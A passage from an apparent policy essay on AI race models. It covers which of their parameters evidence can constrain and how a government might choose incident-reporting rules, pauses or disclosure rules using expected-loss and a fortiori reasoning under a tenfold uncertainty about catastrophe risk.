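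The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence about the yearly risk. If that risk were 1%, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44%. If it were 0.1%, the probability would be 92%. A tenfold difference in risk therefore produces a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1. Forecasts about the period after transformative AI arrives lack even this evidence, because no years of that period have been observed.

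AI produces smaller events, such as security incidents and models that misbehave in tests. If labs reported them consistently, race modelers could use them as Barrett and colleagues used false alarms. But modelers don't yet know whether contained AI incidents and catastrophes have the same causes, or how many such incidents correspond to one catastrophe. Seismologists can make this kind of estimate because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. A thousand earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more therefore suggest about one of magnitude 7 or more.

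### Which race conclusions the evidence can constrain

Spending is the easiest part of a race model to constrain. Company accounts and estimates of computing power already rule out models in which labs' resources stay fixed, and each new year of data is another test.

Diffusion is harder to forecast, but the range is narrow enough to be useful. For a follower six months behind, the rough calculation from computing power gave a catch-up time of 9 to 14 months. That range could help a government planning either a three-month or a two-year pause, even if it doesn't trust the exact figures.

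Evidence about reactions to rivals shows the direction of the reaction more clearly than its size. Structural biologists hurry when they expect competition, and players in the AI race experiment tended to follow a rival's risky choice. Neither finding measures how strongly AI companies react to rivals, but records of how labs respond to each other's releases and pauses could eventually provide an estimate.

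The labs in Gan's model behave identically whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, so comparing real labs' budgets and release dates can't narrow that range, though research on how AI systems fail might. The size of the final prize is almost as hard to estimate. Investors' valuations show what people expect winning to be worth, and those expectations can explain a lab's conduct, but they may be far from what a winner would get.

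These gaps matter because uncertainties multiply. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is small and proportional to both how much labs hurry and how dangerous hurrying is. If an analyst knows the first within a factor of 1.5 and the second within a factor of 10, the forecast has a fifteenfold range. Knowing exactly how much labs hurry would narrow the range only to tenfold.

### When the remaining range changes a decision

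A tenfold range may or may not matter to a decision-maker. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) notes that military analysts use combat models that are almost entirely unvalidated, and looks for legitimate uses for them. One is the *a fortiori* argument: if a policy is worth adopting even under the assumptions least favorable to it, the case for it is stronger under any others.

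Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, measures the cost of policies in the same units, and finds the mild and severe models equally credible. It is considering a rule that requires labs to report serious incidents, which costs 0.2 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth in either model. In the mild model, the chance falls from 5% to 4.5%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.5. In the severe model, it falls from 50% to 45%, which reduces the expected loss by 5. Both reductions exceed the rule's cost, so the government can adopt it without knowing which model is right.

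A year-long pause that also lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but costs 2, is worth adopting in the severe model but not in the mild one. It breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. At the government's present estimate of 27.5%, the pause is worth 2.75, so the government should go ahead unless new evidence brings its estimate below 20%.

Studying the labs could provide such evidence only if the government is confident enough that their present behavior predicts their later behavior. If it is 50% confident, excellent conduct by the labs could lower its estimate to 16%, and it should cancel the pause. If it is only 10% confident, even perfect conduct would lower the estimate only to 25%, and it should still pause. A study of the labs' conduct can't change this decision unless the government's confidence is above one third. Below that, it would do better to spend the money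 on testing whether present behavior predicts later behavior, or on studying the hazard directly.

The answer also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the government counts it as a loss of 500, the pause is worth 2.5 even in the mild model, and both models lead to the same choice.

In both cases the policy reduces the danger whichever model is right, but not every policy does. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, for instance, making capabilities public can lower or raise the risk. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 0.2 and would either lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth or raise it by a tenth. In the severe model, the government should adopt the rule if it is at least 52% sure that the rule helps, and in the mild model if it is at least 70% sure.

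A government that is 75% sure can therefore adopt the rule without settling the tenfold disagreement about danger. It could get that sure by watching how labs' caution changes after a trial of the rule, if it assumes that more caution means less danger and that labs would respond the same way later.
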